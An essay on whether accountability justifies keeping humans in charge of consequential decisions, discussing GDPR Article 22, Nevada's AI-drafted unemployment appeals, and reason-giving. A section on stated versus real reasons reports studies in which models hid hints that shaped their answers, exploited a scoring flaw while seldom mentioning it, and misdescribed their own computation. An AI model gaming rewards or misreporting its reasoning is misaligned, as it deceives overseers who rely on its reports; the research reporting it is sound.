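# Answerability and Contestability: The Accountability Case for Human Decision-Makers

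## The accuracy objection and the accountability reply

Many governments now require a person to make, or at least review, certain decisions that a computer could make alone, such as who receives a welfare benefit or which defendants go home before trial. The best-known rule, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Some American courts have moved in the same direction. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge may not treat an algorithm's risk score as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community under supervision. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, who discusses both rules, found in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that no jurisdiction had precisely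 defined the right or clearly justified it.

The main objection to such rules is about accuracy. Suppose that human officials get ten cases in a hundred wrong and an AI system gets six wrong. A rule that keeps the officials in charge then causes four avoidable errors per hundred cases, or 40,000 in a program with a million applicants. The objection applies whenever an AI system is more accurate than the people it would replace, even if it still makes many errors. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes. Under community pressure, the city went back to human judgment, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate.

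Some lawyers would reverse the rules. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues that where AI outperforms humans, the law should let people demand it, sometimes require institutions to use it, and in certain circumstances prohibit human intervention. Lobel's precedent is aviation, where aircraft may fly with only a thousand feet of vertical separation provided the autopilot is flying. Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), adopts a milder position from Huq, that people should have a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

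All of this holds only if the AI is better, and sometimes it has been much worse. Pasquale (2021), in *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, describes MIDAS, a Michigan system that automatically pursued people for benefit overpayments. It charged more than 40,000 people, and 93 percent of the charges were wrong. MIDAS is old, though, and weak evidence about current models. Existing administration is also a low benchmark. In SNAP, the American food-assistance program, the payment error rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025, counting both overpayments and underpayments. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have already invested in AI that looks for problem cases.

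Defenders of human decision-makers can dispute the accuracy figures case by case. They can also accept the figures and argue that accuracy isn't all that matters, because an institution with power over people needs someone who can give reasons, take questions, bear consequences and hear appeals. A 2023 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog gives the example of a refused loan applicant, who can ask the financial advisor for reasons, object to them, and then appeal to a supervisor or a regulator.

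Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, reached a similar conclusion. He and his collaborators compared AI models with human judges on a choice-of-law problem, in which a court must decide which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. The models applied the rules without mistake, while the judges were inconsistent and occasionally got facts or law wrong. Posner still wanted people to settle the close calls. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* quotes him from an April 2026 lecture: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." This view is easiest to defend in close calls, since neither answer is clearly wrong. It is harder to defend preferring the human when the human is wrong and the AI would have been right.

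The most quoted precursor of the reply is a page reportedly from an IBM training course, which reads "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a tweet of February 2017, whose poster dated the page to internal IBM training in 1979. The page had turned up among the work documents of the poster's father, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding a copy, but this is weak evidence against the attribution because branch offices commonly produced material that nobody archived. Both the date and the attribution to IBM therefore rest on the poster's word.

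The slide's conclusion does not follow from its premise. Even if no computer can be accountable, a computer might still be allowed to make management decisions. The conclusion requires two further premises, that whoever makes such decisions must be accountable and that nobody else, such as the manager who installed the computer, can be accountable in the computer's place. A usable version of the argument has to include both, and it first needs a definition of accountability.

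### Accountability, answerability and contestability

The standard definition of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration who thought the word had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions". *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007) narrowed it to a social relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an organization, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which is a person or body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences.

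Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check, using data gathered from the web, flagged her by mistake. Taylor is the decision subject, the person the decision is about, and the agency that turned her down is the actor. A court, a regulator, a legislative committee, or Taylor herself might act as a forum and call the agency to account.

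The agency has to explain how it reached the decision and justify the decision as right or acceptable. The explanation is that the check returned a flag and the agency refuses applicants with flags. A justification would require the flag to be correct and to be a proper ground for refusing someone a home. In Taylor's case, the agency could have given a true explanation and had no justification. The forum questions the agency to find this out.

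Bovens requires that an actor could face consequences, since otherwise the actor is merely volunteering information. These consequences can include bad publicity or having the decision blocked or amended, as well as fines and dismissals. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still secure redress by exposing a failure to a parliament that can. Transparency alone is not accountability on this definition. If the housing agency published all the source code of its background check, a forum would have useful material, but no particular body would yet be examining the agency's conduct. Consultation is not accountability either, because it comes before a decision, and accountability in Bovens's sense comes after one.

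Answerability, one part of accountability, means giving reasons for one's decisions and responding to questions about them. An agency can be answerable even if it never changes a decision in response to those questions. Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) points out that the right to contest takes many forms, from an appeal in court to a challenge to an election result. People need a good explanation of a decision before they can tell whether it is worth contesting. One rough measure of contestability is the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer changes.

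Accountability and contestability do not always occur together. A legislature might question the head of the housing agency for a week while Taylor stays without a home, or a clerk might correct her file without anyone explaining the mistake. The second is closer to what happened. The mistake came to light when, in O'Neil's words, "one conscientious human being" checked. Taylor was lucky that this person did, whereas if her case had been contestable, she could have compelled someone to check.

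### The argument in four premises

With these terms the accountability reply can take a form that is open to testing:

1. Those who hold power over others owe them reasons, answers to questions, liability to sanction, and appeal.
2. There is at least one of these that an AI system cannot supply.
3. Developers, records and automated appeals do not make up the lack.
4. What a human decision-maker adds in accountability outweighs the accuracy lost.

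It follows that some decisions should stay with humans even where AI is more accurate. The argument needs all four premises, so it fails if any one of them is false. The conclusion could still be true, since people also defend human decision-makers on other grounds. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), for example, argues from human dignity that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, a moral agent must own the decision, even if experts agree that the machine's decision is correct.

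The idea that power carries duties of this kind (premise 1) is old. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds them in Clause 61 of Magna Carta, the English charter of 1215. The clause set up a body of twenty-five barons, any four of whom could bring a grievance to the king and demand redress, backed by military force. A modern American example is *Goss v. Lopez*, in which the Supreme Court held that a school may not suspend a pupil for even ten days without notice of the charges and, if the pupil denies them, an explanation of the evidence and a chance to tell their side.

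Pasquale draws four core features of due process, the procedural protections a government owes a person before acting against them, from such cases. Except in the most trivial or routine matters, people should be able to tell their side of the story, have a human decide, learn the reasons for the decision, and appeal it.

Three of these match the duties in premise 1 fairly well. The requirement of a human decision-maker does not, and including it in the premise would assume what the argument has to prove. Pasquale concedes that no court of last resort seems to have ruled on whether a human must conduct the hearing, and infers the requirement from the fact that the case law developed around humans confronting other humans. This inference is weak because the courts had no alternative to consider. Pasquale's better support is a principle of "role-reversibility", taken from the legal scholars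 Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, which holds that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to judgment.

Huq challenges premise 1 by arguing that officials often owe no reasons. Police stop people in the street, the Supreme Court declines to hear cases, and legislatures rewrite the law, all without formal justification. Defenders can reply that the duties apply only to serious decisions about particular people, but they then have to say how serious a decision must be.

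Premise 2 is a weaker claim than the one on the IBM slide. It would hold even if an AI system could give reasons and answer questions, as long as nothing could count as sanctioning it. Kun considers the possibility of sanction essential, but says AI is unaccountable "in too many cases" today, which leaves room for that to change. Andy Masley rejects the premise outright in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*. He argues that punishment is only a clumsy way to improve behavior, and that engineers can constantly monitor a computer and rewrite it when it goes wrong, which nobody may do to an employee. Masley's case is strong if sanctions exist only to improve behavior, but they may also settle what a wrongdoer owes the person wronged, which reprogramming doesn't do.

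The accountable party need not be the machine, which is why the argument needs premise 3. A developer builds an AI system and a deployer uses it to make or support decisions, and a court can question and fine either. Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system caused the harm autonomously. Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* presents the law as an inversion of the IBM slide, in which those behind the computer must answer because the computer cannot. The opposing worry is a responsibility gap, where an autonomous system causes harm for which no person seems fairly to blame.

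Two other substitutes are audit trails and automated appeals. An audit trail is a stored record from which someone can later reconstruct a decision. In an automated appeal, an AI system reviews a contested decision and rules on the appeal. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) raises this possibility after noting that existing review procedures always assume a human reviewer. Premise 3 has to hold even if an institution combines all of these substitutes, so that the audit trail provides information, the automated appeal changes wrong decisions, and the deployer's liability provides consequences.

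The weighing in premise 4 assumes that a human decision-maker adds accountability. A nominal reviewer, who formally approves AI outputs without the time, information or authority to decide otherwise, adds very little, and an institution that relies on one may accept the drawbacks of human involvement for almost no gain in accountability. People are opaque too, and Lobel wants humans and machines compared on explainability, how easily someone can trace their failures, and liability, as well as accuracy.

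The accountability reply differs from a more familiar defense of human review, which is that people catch the machine's mistakes. That defense is a claim about accuracy, and studies of human reviewers could refute it. Taylor's story usually illustrates the accuracy defense, because the software erred and a person noticed. A version in which the flag was correct would better illustrate the accountability reply. Taylor would still be entitled to learn why the agency refused her, to dispute whether such a flag should be grounds for denying anyone a home, and to take that dispute to someone with the power to reverse the refusal. None of this requires the official to judge applications better than the software does. The size of the accuracy gap still matters to premise 4, however, since a defender who accepts four extra errors in a hundred may well reject forty.

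### Three forms of a right to a human decision

Governments have endorsed quite different rules under the same name. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI decision-making in favor of a human, and a right to exclude machines from certain kinds of decisions. With a right to contest, Taylor could appeal the software's refusal to an official. With a right to opt out, she could ask for an official from the start. Under exclusion, the agency could not leave the decision to software, even if she preferred it.

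Existing rules do not always take a single form. Article 22 of the GDPR includes a right to contest automated decisions, but Huq reads it as a fairly general opt-out. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights called for an opt-out "where appropriate". Canada's directive on automated decision-making comes closest to exclusion. As *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes it, the directive requires a human to make the final decision whenever a federal system falls in either of the two highest impact levels, though software may still assist.

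If humans err more than the AI does, the forms differ in how many decisions they expose to human error. A right of appeal exposes only the decisions that are challenged, an opt-out only those about people who ask for a human, and exclusion of AI every decision in the category. The accountability argument also supports a right of appeal most directly, because accountability in Bovens's sense begins after the decision. It supports exclusion only with the added premise that the person who answers for a decision must be the person who made it. Pasquale holds something close to this, citing the Supreme Court's rule in *Morgan v. United States* that the one who hears must be the one who decides.

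Pasquale also doubts that the choice should lie with the decision subject. Pasquale imagines a disability program that offers claimants an extra $20 a month if they let a machine-learning system watch their social media accounts and stop their benefits, without appeal, once it finds them fit for work. People in need might well accept. A waivable right would then protect them least when they are poorest, and Pasquale concludes that courts should refuse to enforce such bargains.

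Every version of the right depends on being able to tell a human decision from an AI decision, and *The right to human decision* warns that hybrids of the two will blur the line. If an official at the housing agency reads a file that software summarized and signs a refusal that software recommended, the decision is nominally human, but Taylor might learn no more by questioning the official than by questioning the software.

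## Giving reasons for a decision

If Catherine Taylor asks why the housing agency refused her, the agency owes her three things. It should name the factors it used, such as the flag from the background check. It should state the rule that led from those factors to a refusal, for instance that the agency rejects anyone with a certain kind of criminal record. It should also give a justification that a person or body accepts as its own and will defend, or withdraw if Taylor shows that it is mistaken. Software can report the factors and the rule, but people disagree about whether it can supply the justification.

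In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: improving the decision, helping the person affected to challenge it, respecting both parties as people who act on reasons, and making the institution's authority easier to accept. They argue that machine explanations serve only the last purpose, because giving reasons works mainly through its effect on a human decision-maker. An official who expects to write reasons takes more care and avoids outcomes that would be embarrassing to defend. Having to produce an explanation does not affect a program in this way, but the explanation may still persuade people to accept a bad decision.

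The argument about better decisions looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Developers have since trained language models to write out their reasoning before they answer, which often makes their answers more accurate. So producing reasons can improve a machine's decisions too, although the improvement doesn't come from a fear of embarrassment.

### Explainability, answerability and reciprocity

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher John Tasioulas gives a more thorough argument that the reasons machines give fall short. His argument concerns AI systems that would replace appeal judges rather than assist them, and it begins with a point in favor of AI. The rule of law requires congruence, meaning that officials actually apply the law they have announced, and humans often do this badly. In one study of randomly assigned American asylum cases, one judge admitted 5 percent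 of applicants and another 88 percent. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would therefore accept an AI judge, however it arrived at its opinions, if they persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions do.

Tasioulas replies that the method matters as well as the result. On this account, the rule of law exists mainly to respect rational autonomy, people's capacity to step back from their inclinations, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on their conclusion. People can plan their lives around the law only if officials follow it. Tasioulas thinks officials should also base their decisions on the law, rather than merely reach decisions that happen to agree with it.

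The argument about explainability begins with the possibility that there is no explanation to give, since even the developers of a large neural network often cannot say why it produced a particular output. If there is an explanation, it may be too technical for the person affected to understand. Even an explanation they understand may be the wrong kind. Researchers found that a system trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background of the pictures. Such a system could be right almost every time without any good reason for its answers. Similarly, Lex Machina, a program that forecasts American patent cases, uses data such as the names of the judges and law firms. Its forecasts may be excellent, but the name of a law firm is not a legal reason to decide a case against its client.

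The fourth step is that even if the system produces a proper legal justification, that justification might have played no part in the decision. A separate program might even have written it afterwards. Tasioulas compares such a justification to fool's gold.

Tasioulas holds that even if engineers solved all of these problems, an AI judge would still lack answerability, in a sense narrower than giving reasons and taking questions. Human judges are answerable in this sense because they have committed themselves to the law, to deciding cases by it, and to their decision as the one the law requires. Even a litigant who thinks the decision wrong can value that a judge took responsibility for it. On this view, an AI system cannot make commitments because it cannot step back and consider whether the legal system deserves its support.

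Somebody chose to install the system, and others chose its training data. Tasioulas accepts that these people are answerable, but only for the system in general and to everyone it affects. None of them decided Taylor's case, and Tasioulas wants a person to decide it and defend that decision to her.

The remaining value is reciprocity. Judges and litigants live under the same law and use the same capacity to reason about it. At a trial, the parties argue that they followed the law, and by giving reasons, the judge can show that those arguments were answered. Tasioulas thinks nothing like this is possible when the judge lacks the capacities that the parties exercise.

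The explainability argument depends on facts about technology that could change, while the answerability argument depends on a claim about what AI is. The chapter, which grew out of a 2021 lecture, supports that claim largely by pointing to systems that pursue whatever goal their designers set. Current language models can criticize a rule while applying it and revise an answer when given a good argument, though it is unclear whether that amounts to commitment. A more lasting difference may be that a judge can be asked to honor the reasons they gave last year, whereas a deployer can replace a model overnight with another that never gave those reasons.

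Tasioulas does not claim that these arguments alone rule out AI judges, whose procedural failings have to be weighed against gains in consistency and efficiency for each proposed use. Tasioulas answers the objection that human judges often fall short of these ideals themselves by saying that human adjudication at least makes it possible to meet them. That possibility matters much less to a benefits claimant who receives a form letter than it does in an appeal court that publishes long opinions.

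### Human decisions without reasons

Huq used street stops, refusals to hear a case and legislation as examples to challenge the idea that those who exercise power must always give reasons. Coglianese adds in The Regulatory Review that American due process is flexible about how much explanation a decision needs and what kind. If human institutions may act without giving reasons, it seems unfair to reject AI for not giving them.

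These examples weaken the argument less than they seem to. A police officer writes no opinion before stopping someone, but must be able to point to facts that justified the stop if the person challenges it in court. When the Supreme Court declines a case, a lower court has usually explained the decision that stands. Statutes apply to the public at large, and the legislators who pass them face elections. The refusal Taylor received has none of these features, since it concerned her alone, no earlier decision explained it, and she could not vote the official out.

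Juries are a more serious problem for the accountability reply. A jury can send someone to prison for life without ever saying why. Justice Kristina Stern, in *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, points out that courts assume juries follow the judge's directions but cannot test whether they do. Since the public accepts juries, Stern suggests, the trouble with automated decisions may be less that they lack an explanation than that they lack a human and moral framework. This would still be a defense of human decision-makers, but it would rest on their being human rather than on their giving reasons.

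Wasserman Rozen and colleagues give an explanation more favorable to the accountability reply. They say the law restrains jurors by other means, such as making them deliberate together. Jurors also hear both sides, usually in public, and a higher court can examine the instructions they received. The jury therefore shows that decision-makers need not give reasons where there are enough other safeguards. An official deciding alone from a file has few of these safeguards, but a designer could try to build similar ones around an AI system. A defender of human decision-makers who accepts juries would then need another reason to object to such a system.

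Some decisions need little explanation. In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, Pasquale (2025) gives the example of a driver caught on camera running a red light, where a short description is enough. An automated answer to a sport fishing license application is also enough, provided the applicant can appeal to a person reasonably soon and nearby. Pasquale thinks such cases are relatively rare in government. The duty to give reasons, then, is strongest where an official uses judgment to decide something serious about a particular person, which is all Premise 1 requires.

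### The Nevada unemployment appeals

Language models now write fluent reasons for such decisions. When someone in Nevada appeals a ruling on unemployment benefits, an official called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence and testimony, and issues a written decision. In August 2024, the state approved a contract with Google for a system that would read the hearing transcript and the documents, consult Nevada law and previous appeals, and draft the decision. Under the plan described in Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the referee signs and issues the draft if they agree with it; otherwise they revise it, and the agency investigates the discrepancy.

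The system took longer to build than the agency expected. In March 2026 it was still some weeks from use, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The contract required at least nine in ten of its rulings to be correct, as judged by state workers, and the state wanted a slightly higher rate. In tests on old appeals, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to gather information from all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had since been fixed. At the contractual minimum, a hundred of every thousand drafts would still be wrong, and the referees would have to find them even though each gave plausible reasons.

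*Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award submission by the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, states that referees keep "full authority and accountability for the final decision in every case". It also reports that decision times fell by up to 75 percent. That figure presumably comes from testing, since the launch had not yet happened in March 2026.

How much time the system saves depends on how carefully referees read. The AI can produce a ruling in about five minutes, and The Nevada Independent reports that human review adds 10 to 30 minutes. Without AI, the work takes from 10 minutes to several hours, so a simple appeal might take longer than before. The large savings come in complicated appeals, where a referee has the most to check and a half-hour review is least likely to be enough. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the agency gets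 the savings it wants only if the review is "very cursory".

A referee's careless approval of an AI draft could also be hard to undo, because a Nevada district court cannot substitute its judgment for the referee's on questions of fact. If the AI invents a fact and the referee signs the decision, the court may have to let the invented fact stand. Courts defer because they assume that the referee weighed the evidence, but they would give the same deference to a referee who merely approved a draft.

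Pasquale argues that officials cannot delegate the duty to consider a case, and cites the Australian decision *Tickner v Chapman* in support. A government minister had to consider representations about land that a group of First Nations women held sacred, but relied on a summary of the representations. Justice Burchett held that the minister could have help finding out what the documents contained, but had to evaluate their contents personally. Justice Kiefel added that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view" of the representations.

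Pasquale gives two replies to the suggestion that the AI might simply be doing the job of a law clerk, who drafts opinions for a judge to sign. The first is that a clerk reasons about the facts, while generative AI only predicts the next word. This is not very convincing, because the way a system produces text doesn't settle whether the text applies the law correctly. The second is that the Australian duty falls on the decision-maker's own mind, so a summary by a clerk would be no better. This reply is stronger, but it is an objection to delegation in general and would apply equally to officials who sign whatever their human assistants write.

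Nevada's referees are also in a better position than the minister was, at least if the person who signs the decision also held the hearing. Such a referee has listened to the witnesses and may already have reached a conclusion. Reading and signing a draft that gives good reasons for that conclusion seems no less honest than signing a clerk's draft. A referee risks breaching the duty if they read the draft before reaching a conclusion and look only for a reason to reject it.

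Enforcing the duty is difficult. In another Australian case, the submissions ran to more than 700 pages, and Pasquale does not think that a minister must read every one. The law professor Adam Samaha has considered "thoughtfulness audits" of officials, but doubts whether anyone could define or verify a rubber stamp, and such audits would cost money. American law offers less help than Australian law, because American courts mainly ask whether an agency can explain the connection between the facts and its choice, and a language model can also write that explanation.

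### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Tasioulas assumed in the fourth step of his argument that a human judge's reasons usually cause the decision, but that a machine's reasons may not. Experiments have tested both assumptions.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favored a certain option or data that appeared to reveal the correct one. If a model switched to the option in the hint, the hint had probably caused the switch, and the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek R1's did in 39 percent. Brevity was not the cause of the omissions, because the reasoning that left out the hint was longer on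 average than the reasoning that acknowledged it.

In a further test, the researchers trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring let them earn full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 percent of cases. In five of the six settings, they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models, without giving hints, whether one thing was larger or earlier than another, then asked again with the two reversed. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. This particular fault had nearly disappeared in the stronger models. GPT-4o-mini rationalized in this way on 13 percent of question pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned before answering, did so on only 0.04 percent.

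A third study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which gives the correct sum but was not the method it had used.

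These models are all old, and newer ones may report their reasoning more faithfully. But the experiments show that a model can produce a coherent, relevant argument that omits what determined its answer. A referee in Nevada therefore can't tell from the quality of a draft whether it includes the considerations that produced the recommendation.

People can also be wrong about why they made a decision. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. They gave the quality of the stockings as their reason, and nobody mentioned position. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, almost everyone denied it.

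Choice-blindness experiments go further, because they get people to explain choices they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked them to chothe more attractive face in each pair. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26 percent of the switches. Some justified the choice by details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

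People may not pay close attention when choosing a face, because the choice matters little. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) therefore tested moral opinions instead. They gave 160 people a survey on a trick clipboard that reversed the meaning of two statements after people had rated them. When the researchers asked participants to discuss their answers, 69 percent accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of their original answer.

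These percentages can't be compared with those for the models, because Chen and colleagues counted how often a model disclosed an influence, while Johansson and colleagues counted how often a person spotted a trick. Both kinds of experiment were also designed to separate reasons from causes. The stockings were identical, so shoppers had no good reason for any choice, whereas a referee has a statute and a transcript and may well decide on the grounds they provide. But the human results do rule out one simple argument for preferring people, that they can tell us why they decided and machines cannot. Stern similarly concedes that, under political influence, even a well-intentioned judge's reasons may not reflect everything that led to the decision.

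Machines have one advantage here, because an investigator can run a model on the same file a thousand times, changing only the applicant's name or age, and see what changes the decision. They can't test a referee this way, because the referee would remember the case.

### Causes and commitments

If neither people nor machines reliably report the causes of their decisions, it matters whether answerability requires a true report. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think it usually doesn't. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favor of the act. Their example is John, who fears he has a disease and gives blood to get tested for it. His desire for a test explains why he gave blood, but it is a poor justification, since he could have seen a doctor without putting anyone else at risk.

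Babic and colleagues then point to appeals in American courts. An appeal judge reviews whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not whether the trial judge, perhaps a former prosecutor, secretly favors the police. They conclude that people subject to automated decisions need a right to a justification more than a right to an explanation. A patient low on a waiting list for a kidney wants to know whether the ranking is fair, and a simplified model of the software's calculations wouldn't answer that. They would leave the moral reasoning to people, because they doubt that a machine can settle which values should come first.

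They allow an exception for a judge who took a bribe, but the exception is wider than they suggest. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because of race, and cites a missing required qualification that the employer would have overlooked in someone else. The stated reason is true and would justify the rejection, but it is a pretext, and that would matter to a court hearing a discrimination claim. The causal history of a decision matters whenever the wrong lies in the motive. It also matters when people rely on the stated reason to predict later decisions, as the applicant would by earning the missing qualification in order to reapply.

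Even so, a reason can be useful when nobody knows what caused the decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues quote the legal scholar Frederick Schauer's observation that a reason is typically broader than the decision it supports. If the agency tells Taylor that it refuses everyone with a recent conviction, it has committed itself to a general rule. It must refuse the next applicant with a recent conviction, and it must reconsider Taylor's case if she proves she has none. A forum can hold the agency to both obligations without knowing what the official was thinking.

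Answerability therefore always requires a commitment to the reasons given, but only sometimes a true account of what caused the decision. An institution can make that commitment with reasons drafted by a language model, as long as someone with authority has read and adopted them. This is less than Tasioulas asks for, because the person who adopts the reasons need not have made the decision. So the duty to give reasons does not by itself show that a human must decide. It does require someone willing to take responsibility for the reasons, which a reviewer who signs drafts without reading them has not done.

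Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reaches a compatible position by another route. Critics of explanation requirements argue that only good outcomes matter and that an accurate system provides them. Buijsman answers that the accuracy of a system often fails to carry over to the people who use it. In one experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5 percent of the time alone and 53.9 percent with advice from an AI that was right 86 percent of the time, mostly because they kept to their first answers when it disagreed. Decision subjects also need reasons to correct errors. A person may accept all the facts in a file and object to the reasoning, which is impossible if nobody discloses it. (Whether explanations actually lead people to errors worth appealing is a separate matter.)

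The experiment is awkward for defenders of human decision-makers, because the participants would have done far better by obeying the machine. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system produces better results despite these difficulties, the argument from outcomes no longer counts against it. That leaves the procedural argument that people need reasons for individual decisions to speak up for themselves and keep control of their lives.

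Buijsman proposes that the final decision must be explainable, but the AI need not be. For example, a health insurer's software scores each claim and automatically pays those with high scores. Employees assess all other claims without seeing any AI advice, and a sizable share of these are eventually paid. Anyone whose claim fails can therefore ask the person who examined and rejected it to explain why. The software speeds up the approvals, which few claimants will want to contest.

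Automating approvals while leaving refusals to employees gives people real reasons when they most need them. It works best when one outcome is plainly welcome, and less well when applicants compete for a fixed number of homes or kidneys, because each automatic approval then leaves fewer for everyone else. It also keeps human error in the refusals. If the software would have judged those claims better than the employees, some people lose money because the decision was left to someone who could explain it.

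### What European law requires

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data.

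The company could explain to CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation would not be enough. If the company believes that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which balances the company's interests against the customer's.

Because of the word "actually", a plausible rationalization would not satisfy the judgment, so on this point the court asks for more than Babic and colleagues do. The court asks for less in another respect, because the company must explain how it assessed CK but need not show that the assessment was a good reason to refuse a €10 contract.

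Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that a person makes with help from software. It applies to most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including many used for public benefits, credit and employment. Someone affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if the deployer relied on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it.

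Under a rule like this, someone who lost an unemployment appeal in Nevada could ask what part the AI's draft had played. A truthful answer might be that the referee had signed it unchanged. But Article 86 would not require the agency to prove that the decision was right. Taylor could use it to learn that a flag had led to her being refused. To argue that no one should be denied a home because of such a flag, she would still need someone who had to listen and could act on her argument.

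## Being questioned and bearing the consequences

Suppose the agency writes to Taylor that it refused her because of a recent conviction. The letter covers only the questions its writer expected. At a hearing, Taylor could ask how recent a conviction has to be, and how the agency knows she is the person who was convicted. If the official says any conviction in the past ten years counts, she can bring up a neighbor who got a home despite a conviction four years ago. The official must then point to a difference between the two cases or admit that the agency doesn't follow its own rule. Taylor can also hold the agency to these answers if she applies again.

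### Questioning an official and questioning a model

A model can answer follow-up questions well. Taylor could question one for hours without anyone losing patience, whereas an official might have twenty minutes for her.

Inconsistencies in a model's answers are harder to use than inconsistencies in an official's. If an official gives two conflicting accounts of a refusal, Taylor can ask which is true, and the official loses credibility either way. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get conflicting answers, and the agency can dismiss either one as a stray result. An investigator who ran the model a thousand times might find that it supported the refusal in 600 runs and opposed it in 400, which would show that the agency should not have treated the case as clear. But Taylor received only one answer and can't tell how typical it was. Engineers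 can remove most of the randomness, but a small change in the wording of a question might still change the answer.

A commitment that binds later conduct is the hardest thing for a model to offer. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) takes its account of commitment from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that anyone who asserts something accepts a duty to defend it and whatever follows from it. Someone who says an object is made wholly of copper must also accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminum. Brandom's favorite example is the common law, which judges develop case by case. A judge who departs from precedent must justify the decision to later judges, who may reject it if the justification is poor.

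Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine cannot assert anything, because nobody can hold it responsible for what it produces. They compare AI outputs to the squawks of a parrot that has learned to say "That is red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a measuring instrument, but a person has to vouch for it before others can treat the squawk as testimony. If someone disputes the claim, "the machine said so" may excuse the person who vouched, but it does not justify the claim.

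The comparison understates what current models can do, since they can work out what follows from their statements. Sparrow and Flenady reply that ChatGPT still can't stop at a red light, or be responsible for failing to stop. The point about stopping is weak, because driverless cars do stop at red lights. The point about responsibility depends on whether anyone could hold a machine responsible.

Their position also requires less of humans than it first seems to. Someone can vouch for a machine without knowing how it works, having only watched it perform reliably over time, as long as others have reason to trust that person's judgment. On this view, an agency could vouch for a model's answer to Taylor even if no official had decided her case.

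People who ask questions often want more than information. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) gives the example of someone who borrows a friend's car, parks it safely and sees a passing driver scrape it. The borrower did nothing wrong, but still owes the friend an account of what happened and help with the police report. In other cases the injured person may want an apology, a remedy or a change in behavior. A model can write Taylor an apology, but someone else has to provide the remedy, which in her case is finding her a home.

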